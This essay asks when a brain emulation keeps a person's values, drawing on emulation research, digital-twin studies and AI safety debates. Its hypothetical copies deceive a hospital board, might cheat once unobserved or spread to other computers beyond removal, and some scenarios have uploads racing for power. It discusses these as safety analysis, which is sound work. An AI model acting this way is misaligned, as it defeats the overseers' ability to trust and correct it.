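# When do a brain emulation's values count as the original person's values?

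## What does it mean for a copied brain to keep a person's values?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for making a working computer copy of a particular person's brain. Technicians would scan the brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan and run the model, which should think and act much as the person did. Science fiction writers and some researchers call this "uploading". Nobody has done it with the brain of a human or any other mammal.

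People want to emulate brains for basic neuroscience, for drug testing and as a kind of backup for the person scanned. Another motive, mentioned by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, is that an AI system modeled on a human brain might be easier to align with human values. Some people go further and argue that a copy of a trusted person would itself deserve trust, because it would keep that person's values. That argument depends on what it means to keep someone's values, and there are several accounts of this. Below, "the original" means the biological person at the moment of the scan, and "the emulation" or "the copy" means the running model.

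### Scanning, reconstructing and running a brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divides emulating a brain into three capabilities: scanning the brain, interpreting the scan to build a model, and simulating the model.

The scanning methods that reach the necessary resolution today destroy the brain. Technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image every section, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from section to section while people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map showing which neurons connect to which, and at how many contact points (synapses). The map omits much that a working model needs, such as the strength of each synapse and how readily each cell fires. Modellers have to measure those properties separately, infer them or guess. Finally, a computer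 updates the state of every modelled cell from moment to moment, while a simulated or robotic body supplies sensations and carries out movements.

A simulation of a brain reproduces its outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal process that generates them. Sandberg and Bostrom define the difference formally. The original system has an internal state x, which changes according to x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and it produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system with its own rule F simulates the first if, from a matching starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

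Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the point with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory trace or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain. It also contains too little to specify the writer's values, since many people with different values could have written the same few hundred pages of decent opinions.

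A model counts as an emulation because of how it is built, which does not guarantee that it is accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, measured by comparing the model's predictions with biological data, and report that the field has no standard tests for it.

Sandberg and Bostrom define an emulation as a one-to-one model that has all the "relevant properties" of the original, and they call the choice of those properties a crucial issue. They also argue that builders would need little understanding of the brain as a whole. A complete list of its parts and the rules for how they affect one another might be enough, even if nobody could explain how the parts produce intelligence. If so, a team could build a good copy of a person without knowing where in the model to find a value such as the person's honesty, and could not check for it by inspecting the file.

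### How far the work has got

Complete synapse-level maps of the nervous system exist only for small animals. The first was of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. The largest so far, described in the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), covers 166,700 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour.

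The best-known running model uses an earlier map, of a female fly's brain. Shiu and colleagues published it in 2024, and Zanichelli and colleagues, a group that includes Shiu, describe it in some detail. The model's more than 127,400 neurons all follow one simple rule: they accumulate input, fire at a threshold, and reset. The team fitted a single number, the overall strength of a synapse, to what biologists already knew about the circuit that makes a fly extend its proboscis to sugar. Of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, 91 per cent agreed with experiments. That is impressive for such a crude model, but the predictions cover only two well-studied circuits. The modelled neurons are silent until something stimulates them, and the model omits most neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?*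 (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, notes that the map supplied the pattern of connections and the number of contacts, while everything else came from another model's predictions or from one value assigned to the entire brain.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly, and showed a virtual insect walking, grooming and feeding. It also said it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Eon's claims about its own product deserve some caution. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* traced the brain model to Shiu's published work and noted that Eon had not yet released the new part, the link between brain and body. After the male fly map prompted many amateur demonstrations, Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined those whose code he could find and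 concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that appeared to play a video game had learned one music track and made little use of what it saw.

Mammals are much further off. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of a human brain, which has some 86 billion neurons. Software found roughly 16,000 cells in that sample, and people had fully checked 104 of them.

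Computers can already run models with as many neurons as a human brain. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons at 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They estimated the wiring from brain imaging at a resolution of three millimetres and tuned the model until its activity resembled real scans. After they trained it to predict how participants would rate emotional images, its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.655. So a model can partly predict people's evaluations without a map of anyone's synapses.

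The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the Stanford Digital Brain Project will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people, collected over five years. This kind of imaging cannot resolve single neurons, and the resulting "digital twin" would also be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense.

Forecasts of when a human brain will be emulated are necessarily loose. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, based on a year of research, describes a human emulation as likely "in the next few decades". The research began mainly in the hope of reducing risks from AI, but the article now expresses less confidence that emulation will help, given how fast AI is moving.

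### The roadmap's success levels

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a graded set of criteria for judging whether any future human emulation works, and later writers still use it as a reference point.

| Level | Name | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's objects at a given size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A complete three-dimensional scan at high resolution |
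| 2 | Brain database | A database that joins the scan to the parts list |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | The model shows a substantial range of basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep |
| 4 | Species-generic brain emulation | The model shows the full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | The model's activity resembles the original brain's more than it resembles any other brain's |
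| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The emulation can fill a particular social role, such as a job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | The emulation has the kind of subjective experience the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | The emulation continues the original mind, as the same person or as a surviving successor |

None of these definitions mentions values. The first four levels could not include them, since a brain database has no behaviour and a generic human emulation does not copy any particular person. Level 5 comes closest, because Sandberg and Bostrom list "correct internal and behaviour responses" and the retention of most memories and skills among its relevant properties. A defender of these definitions could fairly reply that correct responses include those that express a person's values, so a level 5 emulation would keep those values too.

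That reply would succeed if the copy were perfect, but Level 5 doesn't require a perfect copy. A copy passes if it is more like the original than like anyone else, so it could still differ greatly from the original. Level 5 also doesn't rank errors, so an emulation that had lost a few school memories might score as well on overall similarity as one that had lost its scruples.

The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology reports that just under five per cent of neurons in the male fly brain are specific to males or differ in form between the sexes. These neurons cluster in regions associated with decision making and help males and females respond differently to the same stimuli. Fly courtship is a long way from human values, but the finding shows that two brains can match almost everywhere and still direct behaviour differently.

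Level 6a sounds more promising, because employers choose people for sensitive jobs partly on character. Sandberg and Bostrom describe its limiting case as a personalised Turing test, in which outsiders who know the person cannot tell whether a reply comes from the person or the emulation. Passing would be strong evidence that the emulation has kept the person's manner, knowledge and everyday conduct. But acquaintances can judge only the situations they see. And for most jobs, a competent newcomer with different priorities could also fill the role.

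Sandberg and Bostrom describe the top levels, 6a, 6b and 6c, as poorly understood and hard to turn into laboratory tests. They included them for completeness but confined their study to levels 1 to 5. They add that it is not obvious how the three relate to one another, or how far success at levels 4 and 5 would bring them about. This restriction was sensible for an engineering roadmap, and Zanichelli and colleagues keep to a similar one in their 2025 survey. They include a scale for "personality-defining characteristics", running from none to a complete profile, but say at the outset that they do not address consciousness or the preservation of personality. Neither document offers a ready-made criterion for whether an emulation has kept a person's values.

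### Consciousness, identity and values

Discussions of uploading often conflate whether the copy is conscious, whether it is the same person as the original, and whether it has the same values. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* has separate levels of success for consciousness (6b) and personal identity (6c), but none for values.

Ordinary cases show that having the same values is different from being the same person. If a trader undergoes a religious conversion at forty, gives away his money and joins a monastery, his friends may say that he has changed beyond recognition. Yet he still has his childhood memories, his debts and his mother, so he is the same person with new values. Two strangers can also care about the same things in the same order of priority and still be two people. One could object that a drastic enough conversion ends one person and begins another, but the second case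 would still show that a copy might have all of someone's values without being that person.

Consciousness is harder to separate from values. A conscious copy could care about different things than the original person did, so showing that a copy is conscious does not show that it kept the person's values. This report defines a person's values as what they care about for its own sake and let guide their choices, so whether an unconscious copy could have values at all depends on what one thinks caring involves. Someone who believes that caring requires feeling will deny that an unconscious copy has values. They can still ask whether whatever guides the copy's choices matches what guided the original person's, which is the relevant question for most decisions about whether to trust the copy.

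The three questions also matter to different people. Someone deciding whether to undergo a destructive scan has good reason to ask about identity, because whether they survive depends on the answer. People affected by the copy's decisions will mostly want to know about its values.

### Mara and her copy

Suppose Mara is a hospital administrator whose board trusts her with a large budget because, over many years, she has put patients ahead of the hospital's prestige and told the board the truth about money when it was unwelcome. Technicians scan her brain and start an emulation, and the board considers giving it the same authority over the budget. With present methods, Mara would be dead by then, but a future scanner might leave her alive. The example allows for both.

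Suppose the copy refuses to fund a cardiac ward that Mara would have funded. The board might conclude that its values have changed, but there are other explanations:

- The copy may hold a different belief, for instance that heart disease in the district is falling.
- It may have lost a skill and misread the accounts.
- It may be in a low mood that will pass.
- It may lack her habit of visiting a department before signing anything.

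In all four cases the copy could care about patients exactly as Mara did. A more worrying possibility is a copy that has her memories, her command of the accounts and her manner in meetings but no longer minds deceiving the board. It would have kept the memories and skills that Sandberg and Bostrom single out at level 5. The categories overlap somewhat. Mara's lifelong habit of giving the board the bad news first may be part of her honesty, and losing it might be a small change of values as well as of routine.

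What would it take, then, for the copy to have kept Mara's values? Four standards suggest themselves.

- Same choices: in any given situation, whether or not it ever arises, the copy is as likely as Mara to choose each of the options.
- Reflective endorsement: after thinking its values over under stated conditions, the copy accepts as its own the same values that Mara would accept under those conditions.
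- Hypothetical approval: Mara, if someone properly informed her about the copy, would judge that it had kept her values.
- Range of paths: the copy's later life and values stay within the courses that Mara's own might have taken, with roughly the probabilities they would have had for her, an idea close to the allowance Sandberg and Bostrom make for noise and chaos in the brain.

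## Why would keeping a trusted person's values make an emulation safe?

Mara's board has to decide whether to give her copy the budget, and the usual case for doing so starts from the trust that Mara has already earned. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. The original deserves trust with a given task and a given degree of power.
2. The emulation keeps whatever made the original trustworthy.
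3. What the emulation kept still governs its conduct in its new circumstances.
4. So the emulation deserves trust with that task and that degree of power.

"Same values" enters the argument at premise 2, the assumption that the original person was trustworthy because of her values. That is probably mostly true of Mara, but her good record also depends on her skill with accounts and on auditors and colleagues who would notice missing money. A brain scan copies her skill but not that oversight. If fear of discovery did more to keep Mara honest than anyone realises, a copy might keep all her values and still cheat once nobody was checking.

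Premise 3 also requires Mara's values to keep guiding the copy, even if it runs faster than she did, holds more power or exists in several instances at once.

Premise 1 is limited to a particular task and degree of power because trust is usually limited in the same way. The board has good evidence about how Mara would handle a hospital budget, but none about how she would handle an army.

### Safe, or only safer?

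*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of ways that neuroscience might help make AI safe, states the idea behind premise 2, that simulations derived from humans should have motivations and values similar to those of humans. People draw two different conclusions from this. The absolute one is that the copy is safe enough for the job, and the comparative one is that it is safer than a mind engineers design from scratch.

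The comparative claim can be true even if the absolute one is false. Mara's board needs the absolute claim because it could hire another human administrator instead. The comparative claim might be enough for someone who expects a company to build a superhuman mind soon anyway.

Most well-known endorsements of emulation compare it with other routes to advanced AI. AISafety.info's *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks emulations would probably be safer but are unlikely to happen. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that Daniel Eth argued in 2017 that emulation is probably the best path to safe human-level AI, especially if the people emulated are particularly moral.

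The same review lists Yudkowsky among those who have given reasons to think emulations are less safe. One reason is that an emulated brain might behave less morally than the biological one, because its surroundings and abilities would be so different. This casts doubt on premise 3, but it doesn't rule out the comparative claim, since a copy of Mara could be worse than Mara and still better than the alternative.

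How safe an emulation seems depends a lot on what it is compared with. In *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley compares emulations with the AI system that designers would build if they succeeded completely. It would want only what is best for the people it serves, and would protect itself only so that it could go on helping them. He argues that no human is like that, not even a very good parent. He thinks enthusiasts for uploading confuse having human desires with caring about other people's desires. But he grants that most people have a working conscience, which makes them less dangerous than a machine that cares only about making paperclips, a stock example of AI design gone wrong.

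So even on Dearnaley's account a typical human copy falls somewhere between a designed mind that turned out well and one that turned out badly. Suppose designers succeed with probability p, and the risk of disaster is s if they succeed and f if they fail. An emulation with risk e is safer than a designed mind when

e < ps + (1 − p)f.

With invented figures of 10 per cent for e, 1 per cent for s and 50 per cent for f, emulation is safer unless the designers' chance of success exceeds about 82 per cent. People who agree about human nature can therefore disagree about emulation because they differ on how likely the designers are to succeed.

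Dearnaley thinks that uploading without aligned AI is more dangerous than AI without uploading. (An aligned AI has goals that match those of the people it is supposed to serve.) But he is describing a society in which many uploads race to make themselves more intelligent, and someone with Stalin's morals might win. The danger he describes comes from that race, so it has much less bearing on one copy that runs a hospital budget while auditors check its work. Dearnaley also accepts that existing laws can restrain people of ordinary ability.

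The comparative claim may also hold only briefly. AISafety.info reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that, if emulations came first, a second transition would follow, to fully synthetic minds that use computing power more efficiently. That transition could also be dangerous, and safe emulations would then help mainly by handling it better than biological humans could.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, instead tie the risk to the order in which research advances and to the state of computer security. They think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because processors would be slower then and its effects more gradual. They also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since more emulations would then exist at the start. They expect emulation to destabilise world politics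 if computing power is easy to steal.

Security matters for Mara's copy too. The four steps concern only the copy as the technicians built it. An intruder could still edit the file, or steal it and run another instance on a different computer. The board could then lose its money even if it was right about Mara's values and about how well the copy preserved them.

### Weak and strong upload sufficiency

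Cole Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) is one of the more explicit recent defences of emulation. Wyeth starts from what he calls an existence proof. Someone could scan a human brain and run the emulation faster than the original. The emulation would be more capable than the original but could still want nearly everything the original wants. If so, near-perfect alignment between a weaker agent and a stronger one is possible, at least for some agents.

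Nobody has run such an emulation, so "existence proof" overstates the evidence, which is mostly Wyeth's forecast of his own behaviour. He says that he would not exploit his emulation, that as an emulation he would not scheme against his original, and that both would still want to protect his family and friends. This is a reasonable forecast for a thoughtful person to make about himself, but the board would want firmer evidence.

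Wyeth then separates two claims:

- Weak upload sufficiency: a typical emulation cares "at least a little bit" about its original.
- Strong upload sufficiency: it is possible to obtain near-perfect alignment between an original and an emulation, even to the point where the emulation acts as the agent of the desires the original had before the scan.

He is confident of the weak claim that an emulation of a psychologically normal person would protect the original person and try to improve her life, if it gained unrivalled power and its own basic needs were secure. He makes an exception for abuses such as running an emulation 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it goes insane.

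Wyeth thinks the strong claim holds approximately, and only for some people. Torture could turn almost any emulation against its original. He also suspects that an emulation made from a single scan would drift from the original unless someone acted to prevent it, so strong sufficiency would weaken to weak sufficiency or something worse.

Weak sufficiency gives Mara's board very little reassurance. It implies that the copy would want Mara to stay alive and well, but the copy could want that and still lie to the board about a deficit. Wyeth isn't trying to reassure third parties. He advocates aligning one agent with one person, and says he does not believe in "human values" as a target.

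Strong sufficiency would help more, because a copy that wants what Mara wants will want patients treated and the board properly informed. But patients benefit only because Mara already cares about them, and a near-perfect copy of an embezzler would embezzle, so the argument depends heavily on premise 1. Strong sufficiency is also a claim about what is possible, so it doesn't establish premise 2, which is about what happened in one particular scan.

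Wyeth also claims that in practice it is very difficult to build an agent that is smarter than a typical person and aligned with her unless an emulation of her, explicit or implicit, lies at its core. He calls this weak upload necessity. If he is right, designers who start from scratch will mostly fail, and p in the formula above is small. His support for the claim is thin. He says he has never seen a convincing plan for alignment apart from uploading, and he knows of no airtight mathematical argument either way.

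Wyeth also finds it plausible that nobody could build a perfectly aligned successor that was not an emulation, a stronger claim he calls strong upload necessity. The AI alignment writer Wei Dai questioned this in the comments on the post, suggesting that there may be facts about the right way to turn someone's vague and conflicting wishes into definite preferences. A designed system could then use those facts, while an emulation might never discover them because the person it copied was not much of a philosopher. Wyeth suspects that there are no such facts, but says his plan does not depend on that. It would be enough for him if some emulations worked out what they wanted, or survived long enough to build something that could.

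### Copies of dangerous people

The most obvious objection to the safety argument is that some people are dangerous, and copying their values accurately would make an emulation more dangerous. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* calls inheriting human motivations a "double-edged sword" because those motivations may include aggression and the pursuit of power.

One commenter on Wyeth's post described, from experience, a chief executive who was charming, good with people and almost completely amoral. The commenter also described distant ancestors who already had religious freedom but left to build communities where nobody could disagree. The executive hides his values, so a selection panel might miss them. The ancestors are in some ways the harder case, because they were sincere and would presumably have done well on any test of honesty or self-sacrifice.

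Strictly speaking, none of these people is a counterexample, because the argument applies only to originals who satisfy premise 1, and nobody proposes giving power to a copy of someone they already know to be a tyrant. The objection does show how much the argument depends on judging character correctly. A board that misjudges a human appointee can dismiss them, but it may find it harder to remove a copy that has spread to other computers.

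Wyeth's answer is to avoid relying on any single copy. Once engineers had tested the technology well, they would emulate more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone. If a few turned out to be sociopaths, the others would band together and enforce norms, as people do now.

Dearnaley estimates that a few per cent of people are sociopaths or psychopaths. If the figure is three per cent, about a quarter of randomly chosen groups of ten will include at least one, but only about one group in seven million will have a majority of them.

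Those odds depend on random selection, and nobody would choose the first emulations at random. A process that rewards ambition or charm could let in several dangerous people for the same reason. The odds also depend on all members having an equal say, which they wouldn't if one emulation could copy itself faster than the rest.

Another commenter worried that someone who owned a private server full of emulations could do anything to them undetected, and that the emulations would have no way to rise up. Wyeth replied that a great many people would have worked on a plan by the time uploading became practical. That prediction may well be right, but it leaves the problem for those people to solve.

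Wei Dai asks why the first emulations would choose to upload everyone else once they had gained power. He mentions the worry that power corrupts and the possibility that minds tend to end up with selfish values. He also fears what people might do with the resources of entire stars or galaxies. Wyeth admits he can't guarantee that even he would be emulated. If he were in the first batch, he says, he would probably bring in many like-minded people and would not try to rule alone. He thinks good government could prevent the worst outcomes, but concedes that humanity's record isn't great, since it has both animal cruelty laws and factory farms.

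Dai's argument is stronger on this point. A system of mutual checks is supposed to work even when some members would rather have no rivals, but Wyeth's version depends on the first members choosing to create their own rivals. An outside authority could require them to, and might set a minimum number of originals before anyone runs the first copy. But then much of the safety would come from that authority, and the emulations' values would matter less than the safety argument suggests.

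Dearnaley would add that having many emulations doesn't help if one becomes far more intelligent than the others. He thinks the only practical remedy is a legal system run by well-aligned AI at least twice as smart as the smartest emulation. That remedy requires people to build aligned AI first, so it doesn't help anyone who hopes to use emulation as a substitute for aligned AI.

### Choosing whom to emulate

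Another response is to choose the originals carefully. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) compare this to selecting judges or astronauts. They assume that the emulation begins as an exact replica, including the donor's value system, and then develops through its own experiences. In effect, they take premise 2 for granted and work on premise 1.

They take their list of values from a social psychology scheme with ten types, including power, tradition, security and benevolence. They would look for someone who values achievement, self-direction and stimulation (novelty and challenge) highly, and tradition and power less. They would also look for benevolence and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and for nature), so that the emulation starts with a sense of social justice and honesty.

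Benevolence and universalism are sensible values to look for. Achievement, self-direction and stimulation are on the list because studies link them to life satisfaction, which is different from being safe to trust. Contented people may have less reason to turn on others, but many are careless with other people's money. The list omits conformity, which in this scheme includes restraint from acts likely to harm others.

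Feygin and colleagues also want a donor who is fairly passive and averse to conflict. Mara might fail that test. She earned the board's trust partly by telling it unwelcome things that a more agreeable administrator would have kept quiet about. As premise 1 implies, the right character depends on the job, and a general profile of a good donor probably won't reflect this.

Their advice on procedure is more persuasive. They reject a popular election and recommend choosing among volunteers aged between 21 and 65 who give informed consent. They would exclude the project's staff and their relatives, who might feel pressure to take part. They also suggest a training period modelled on the American space programme, which put its early astronauts through about 570 hours of classes in a year. During training, the organisers could get to know the candidates, who could still change their minds.

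If the scan is destructive, the only volunteers will be people who are willing to die for the project or who are confident that they would survive as software. Some will be altruists and others unusually fond of risk, and interviewers may not be able to tell them apart.

Selection also raises a political problem. Wyeth suggests choosing the first few batches for philosophical competence, so that they don't lock in a mistake for everyone. Dai replies that many people would oppose a group whose views didn't represent their own. He expects, for example, that selecting for philosophical skill would greatly over-represent atheists. Premise 1 doesn't specify who must trust the person being emulated. Mara's board can say whom its hospital trusts, but no comparable body can do this for humanity.

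Feygin and colleagues also don't believe that choosing the right person would be enough. They think an emulation would inevitably become superintelligent, far beyond any human in ability. They consider it highly probable that it would turn malicious at some point, because it would not die. That prediction is speculative, but if they are right, careful selection only delays the danger, and premise 3 eventually fails.

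### What testing would do to the copy

The argument so far concerns the danger an emulation might pose to others. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, ask what people might do to an emulation while making it safe. Their central example is Emma, a hypothetical emulation that a company builds in 2080.

The company scans thousands of volunteers and sets many of Emma's parameters to averages across their brains, so she is not a copy of anybody and starts out incoherent. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, she resembles someone dreaming or in psychosis, and after roughly another million she can think clearly. The company then tests her in virtual worlds, often tricking her into believing she has escaped. When she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her parameters and tests her again. This goes on for billions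 of subjective years, spread over many copies.

Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this treatment:

- creating her for the company's purposes
- destroying many versions of her
- making her suffer
- deceiving her
- brainwashing her
- keeping her under surveillance
- exploiting her labour
- confining her
- stunting her abilities
- denying her any political voice

They are pessimistic about finding a morally acceptable way to develop AI through emulation, because so many of these wrongs seem inherent in making such a mind safe. They don't claim that Emma's treatment would be typical, or that no ethical method exists. In their view, doubts about consciousness don't remove the problem, because even a one per cent chance that Emma has interests like a human's would mean that the company had to justify what it did.

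The safety argument does not apply to Emma, because she has no original for anyone to trust. The board would want a faithful copy of Mara to keep her values, so it would have no reason to reshape them. It would also have a strong reason not to, because every edit would make the copy less like the person whose record justified the trust. If the three premises hold, the copy could avoid the brainwashing and much of the stunting.

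The board would still need to find out whether they hold. Its most informative tests might involve telling the copy that nobody was watching, or staging a crisis and deleting the instance afterwards. Those tests require deception, surveillance and confinement, and deletion might amount to killing someone. Mara could agree to the tests before the scan, but Emma could not, because any consent from her would come from the same process that shaped her mind. The copy would be the one to undergo the tests, though, and it might withdraw the agreement on waking.

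## Is it enough that the emulation makes the same choices?

The same-choices standard is attractive because Mara's board can observe what her copy decides but can't directly observe what it cares about. To meet the standard, the copy only has to be as likely as Mara to make each choice in every one of a stated set of situations.

To make this exact, call the set of situations S. In a situation s, Mara would choose option a with probability M(a | s), and the copy would choose it with probability C(a | s). The distance between them is half the sum of the absolute differences over all the options:

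d(s) = ½ Σ |M(a | s) − C(a | s)|

The copy meets the standard if d(s) is no greater than some tolerance ε in every situation in S.

Statisticians call this the total variation distance. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when Mara and the copy would never choose the same option. Say three firms bid for a cleaning contract, and Mara would pick them with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If the copy's probabilities are 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the distance is half of 0.1 + 0 + 0.1, which is 0.1. So the copy is at most ten percentage points more likely than Mara to pick any particular firm, or to pick from any particular group of firms.

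Failing the standard doesn't show that a copy's values have changed, because a false belief or a lost skill can also change its choices. It is harder to say whether passing the standard would show that its values have stayed the same.

### Which situations count

The distances depend heavily on which situations are in S. Suppose the board lists 1,000 situations. In 999 routine situations, the copy's probabilities equal Mara's. In the last, an insurer has overpaid the hospital and nobody else has noticed. Mara would certainly report it and the copy certainly wouldn't. The average distance over the list is 0.001, which looks excellent, but the largest distance is 1, the worst possible. If the board had left the overpayment off its list, both figures would be 0.

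Weighting situations by how often they arise makes the average even less informative. An overpayment that happens once in ten years would barely affect it, even though the board wanted an honest administrator for cases like this.

A worst-case rule, by contrast, is too strict. Over a large enough set of choices, it would reject a copy for preferring a different brand of stapler. A sensible compromise is to tolerate less difference as the stakes rise, but someone must then decide which choices matter, and they can't work that out from a table of Mara's choice probabilities. No board can test more than a small part of a large set either, which is a problem for the other standards too.

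Small tolerances also add up. If the copy differs from Mara by a distance of 0.01 in every decision, over 200 independent decisions there is at least an 87 per cent chance that it departs at least once from what she would have done. Most such departures would probably be trivial, but the tolerance alone doesn't guarantee that.

The distance must also be measured using the individual's own probabilities. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) uses the same measure to compare a population's simulated answers with its real ones. On held-back questions, the simulation's distance was 0.0449, compared with 0.0556 for using the national figure. That is useful for opinion research, but a simulation could score a perfect 0 and be wrong about every individual. If half the population supports a policy and half opposes it, a simulation that reverses everyone's answer still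 gets the totals right. Mara's board needs her own probabilities, which are hard to obtain because she usually faces a given decision only once.

### The noise ceiling

Researchers usually get around this by counting how often an imitation gives the same answer as the person did. People don't always repeat their own answers, so the researchers ask each person twice and compare the imitation's score with how often the person's two answers match, a benchmark often called the noise ceiling.

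Department heads regularly ask Mara for extra money, and she either approves the request (A) or sends it back with questions (B). She picks A with probability 0.9. Two of her independent answers agree (both A or both B) with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so her noise ceiling is 82 per cent. A copy that always picks A agrees with her 90 per cent of the time.

In general, if Mara picks A with probability m and the copy picks it with probability c, they agree with probability mc + (1 − m)(1 − c). When m is above one half, this probability keeps rising until c reaches 1. With m at 0.9, copies with different values of c would agree with Mara at the following rates.

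| How often the copy picks A | Agreement with Mara | Share of the noise ceiling | Distance from Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 110% | 0.10 |
| 90% | 82% | 100% | 0 |
| 80% | 74% | 90% | 0.10 |
| 75% | 70% | 85% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 50% | 61% | 0.40 |

The copy that always approves scores higher than the copy that matches Mara exactly, even though it never says no and the board trusts Mara partly because she sometimes does. It also scores far higher than the copy that approves 80 per cent of the time, although both copies' approval rates are equally far from hers.

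The retest is an imperfect benchmark in other ways. Mara may remember her earlier answers, which would make her two sets of answers agree more, or she may have changed her mind since, which would make them agree less.

A better method would compare frequencies. Technicians could restore the copy from the same saved state a thousand times and record the fraction of runs, c, in which it picks A. They could then count each of Mara's answers as 1 for A and 0 for B, and penalize the copy by the squared difference between c and that number. If Mara picks A with probability m, the expected penalty is m(1 − c)² + (1 − m)c², which is lowest when c equals m. With m at 0.9, a copy that matches her frequency would average 0.09, and one that always picks A would average 0.10. The difference is small, so the method needs many answers from Mara, and if the scan is destructive, she has to give them all before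 it.

### What digital twins have shown

Nobody can yet run these comparisons on a human emulation. The closest experiments use large language models. Researchers give a model information about a real person, tell it to answer as that person would, and call the result a digital twin.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, ran the best-known early study. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, and a language model then imitated each person from the transcript. The people and their imitations answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers attitudes and behaviour, and the people answered again two weeks later. The imitations matched the people's original answers 68.85 per cent of the time, compared with 81.25 per cent for the people's own second answers. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 85 per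 cent, which later writers usually quote.

This was much better than random guessing, which would have scored 27 per cent. But models given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology already reached 71 per cent of the ceiling. On a decision like Mara's, a model could reach 85 per cent of the ceiling and still choose the rarer option two and a half times as often as she does.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a public dataset, *Twin-2K-500*, for the same purpose. They asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions over several weeks, held back the answers to a set of experiments on judgement and buying, and had language models acting as each person's "twin" predict them. The twins scored 71.72 per cent. People who answered the same questions again scored 81.72 per cent against their own earlier answers, so the twins reached about 88 per cent of the people's own consistency.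 However, the scoring gave partial credit for near misses, so random guessing scored 59.17 per cent. The twins closed only about 56 per cent of the gap between random guessing and the people's own consistency.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, and added comparisons that the earlier work on this dataset had lacked. Twins given a person's full record scored 0.748 for accuracy. Models given only the person's demographics scored 0.746, models given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The full record helped to rank people against one another, but the average correlation between people and their twins was only about 0.20. The twins' answers were also closer to those of the model given no personal information than to those of the people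 they represented.

A model can thus have a low average error and still fail to capture the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports the same problem with personality questionnaires, where many models stayed close to general expectations about how people score.

Newer models have not removed the difficulty. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the prediction tasks from *Twin-2K-500* with six models, whose accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 per cent. The models reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 psychological effects tested. In one task, people guess a series of random outcomes, and the best strategy is always to guess the more likely one. All six models did this, as did the twins built by Toubia and colleagues, but only about 30 per cent of people do.

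The twins also differed from people on questions with more moral weight. In one scenario, a vaccine carries a 5 per cent risk of death but protects against a flu that kills 10 per cent of those who catch it. About 45 per cent of the people in the dataset refused the vaccine, compared with 4 per cent of their twins in the original study. The twins failed to reproduce something that guided many people's choices, apparently either the view that causing a death is worse than allowing one or a lower level of trust in doctors.

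The most relevant experiment for Mara's board tested whether a language model could predict people's answers to dilemmas in which values conflict. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 such dilemmas, and another model predicted their answers. It was right 40.0 per cent of the time with the full interview and 39.2 per cent with no information about the person. Predicting the majority answer for everyone was right 40.7 per cent of the time.

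Su and colleagues also used a separate model to examine the 453 wrong predictions on multiple-choice questions. In 85 per cent of cases, it found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The interviews did raise the accuracy of personality type predictions from 33 to 54 per cent. People had described their character well enough, but not the rules they use to settle hard cases. The sample is small, and the study did not retest participants to estimate the highest accuracy that predictions could reach, but its confidence intervals make a gain of more than about three points in predicting choices unlikely.

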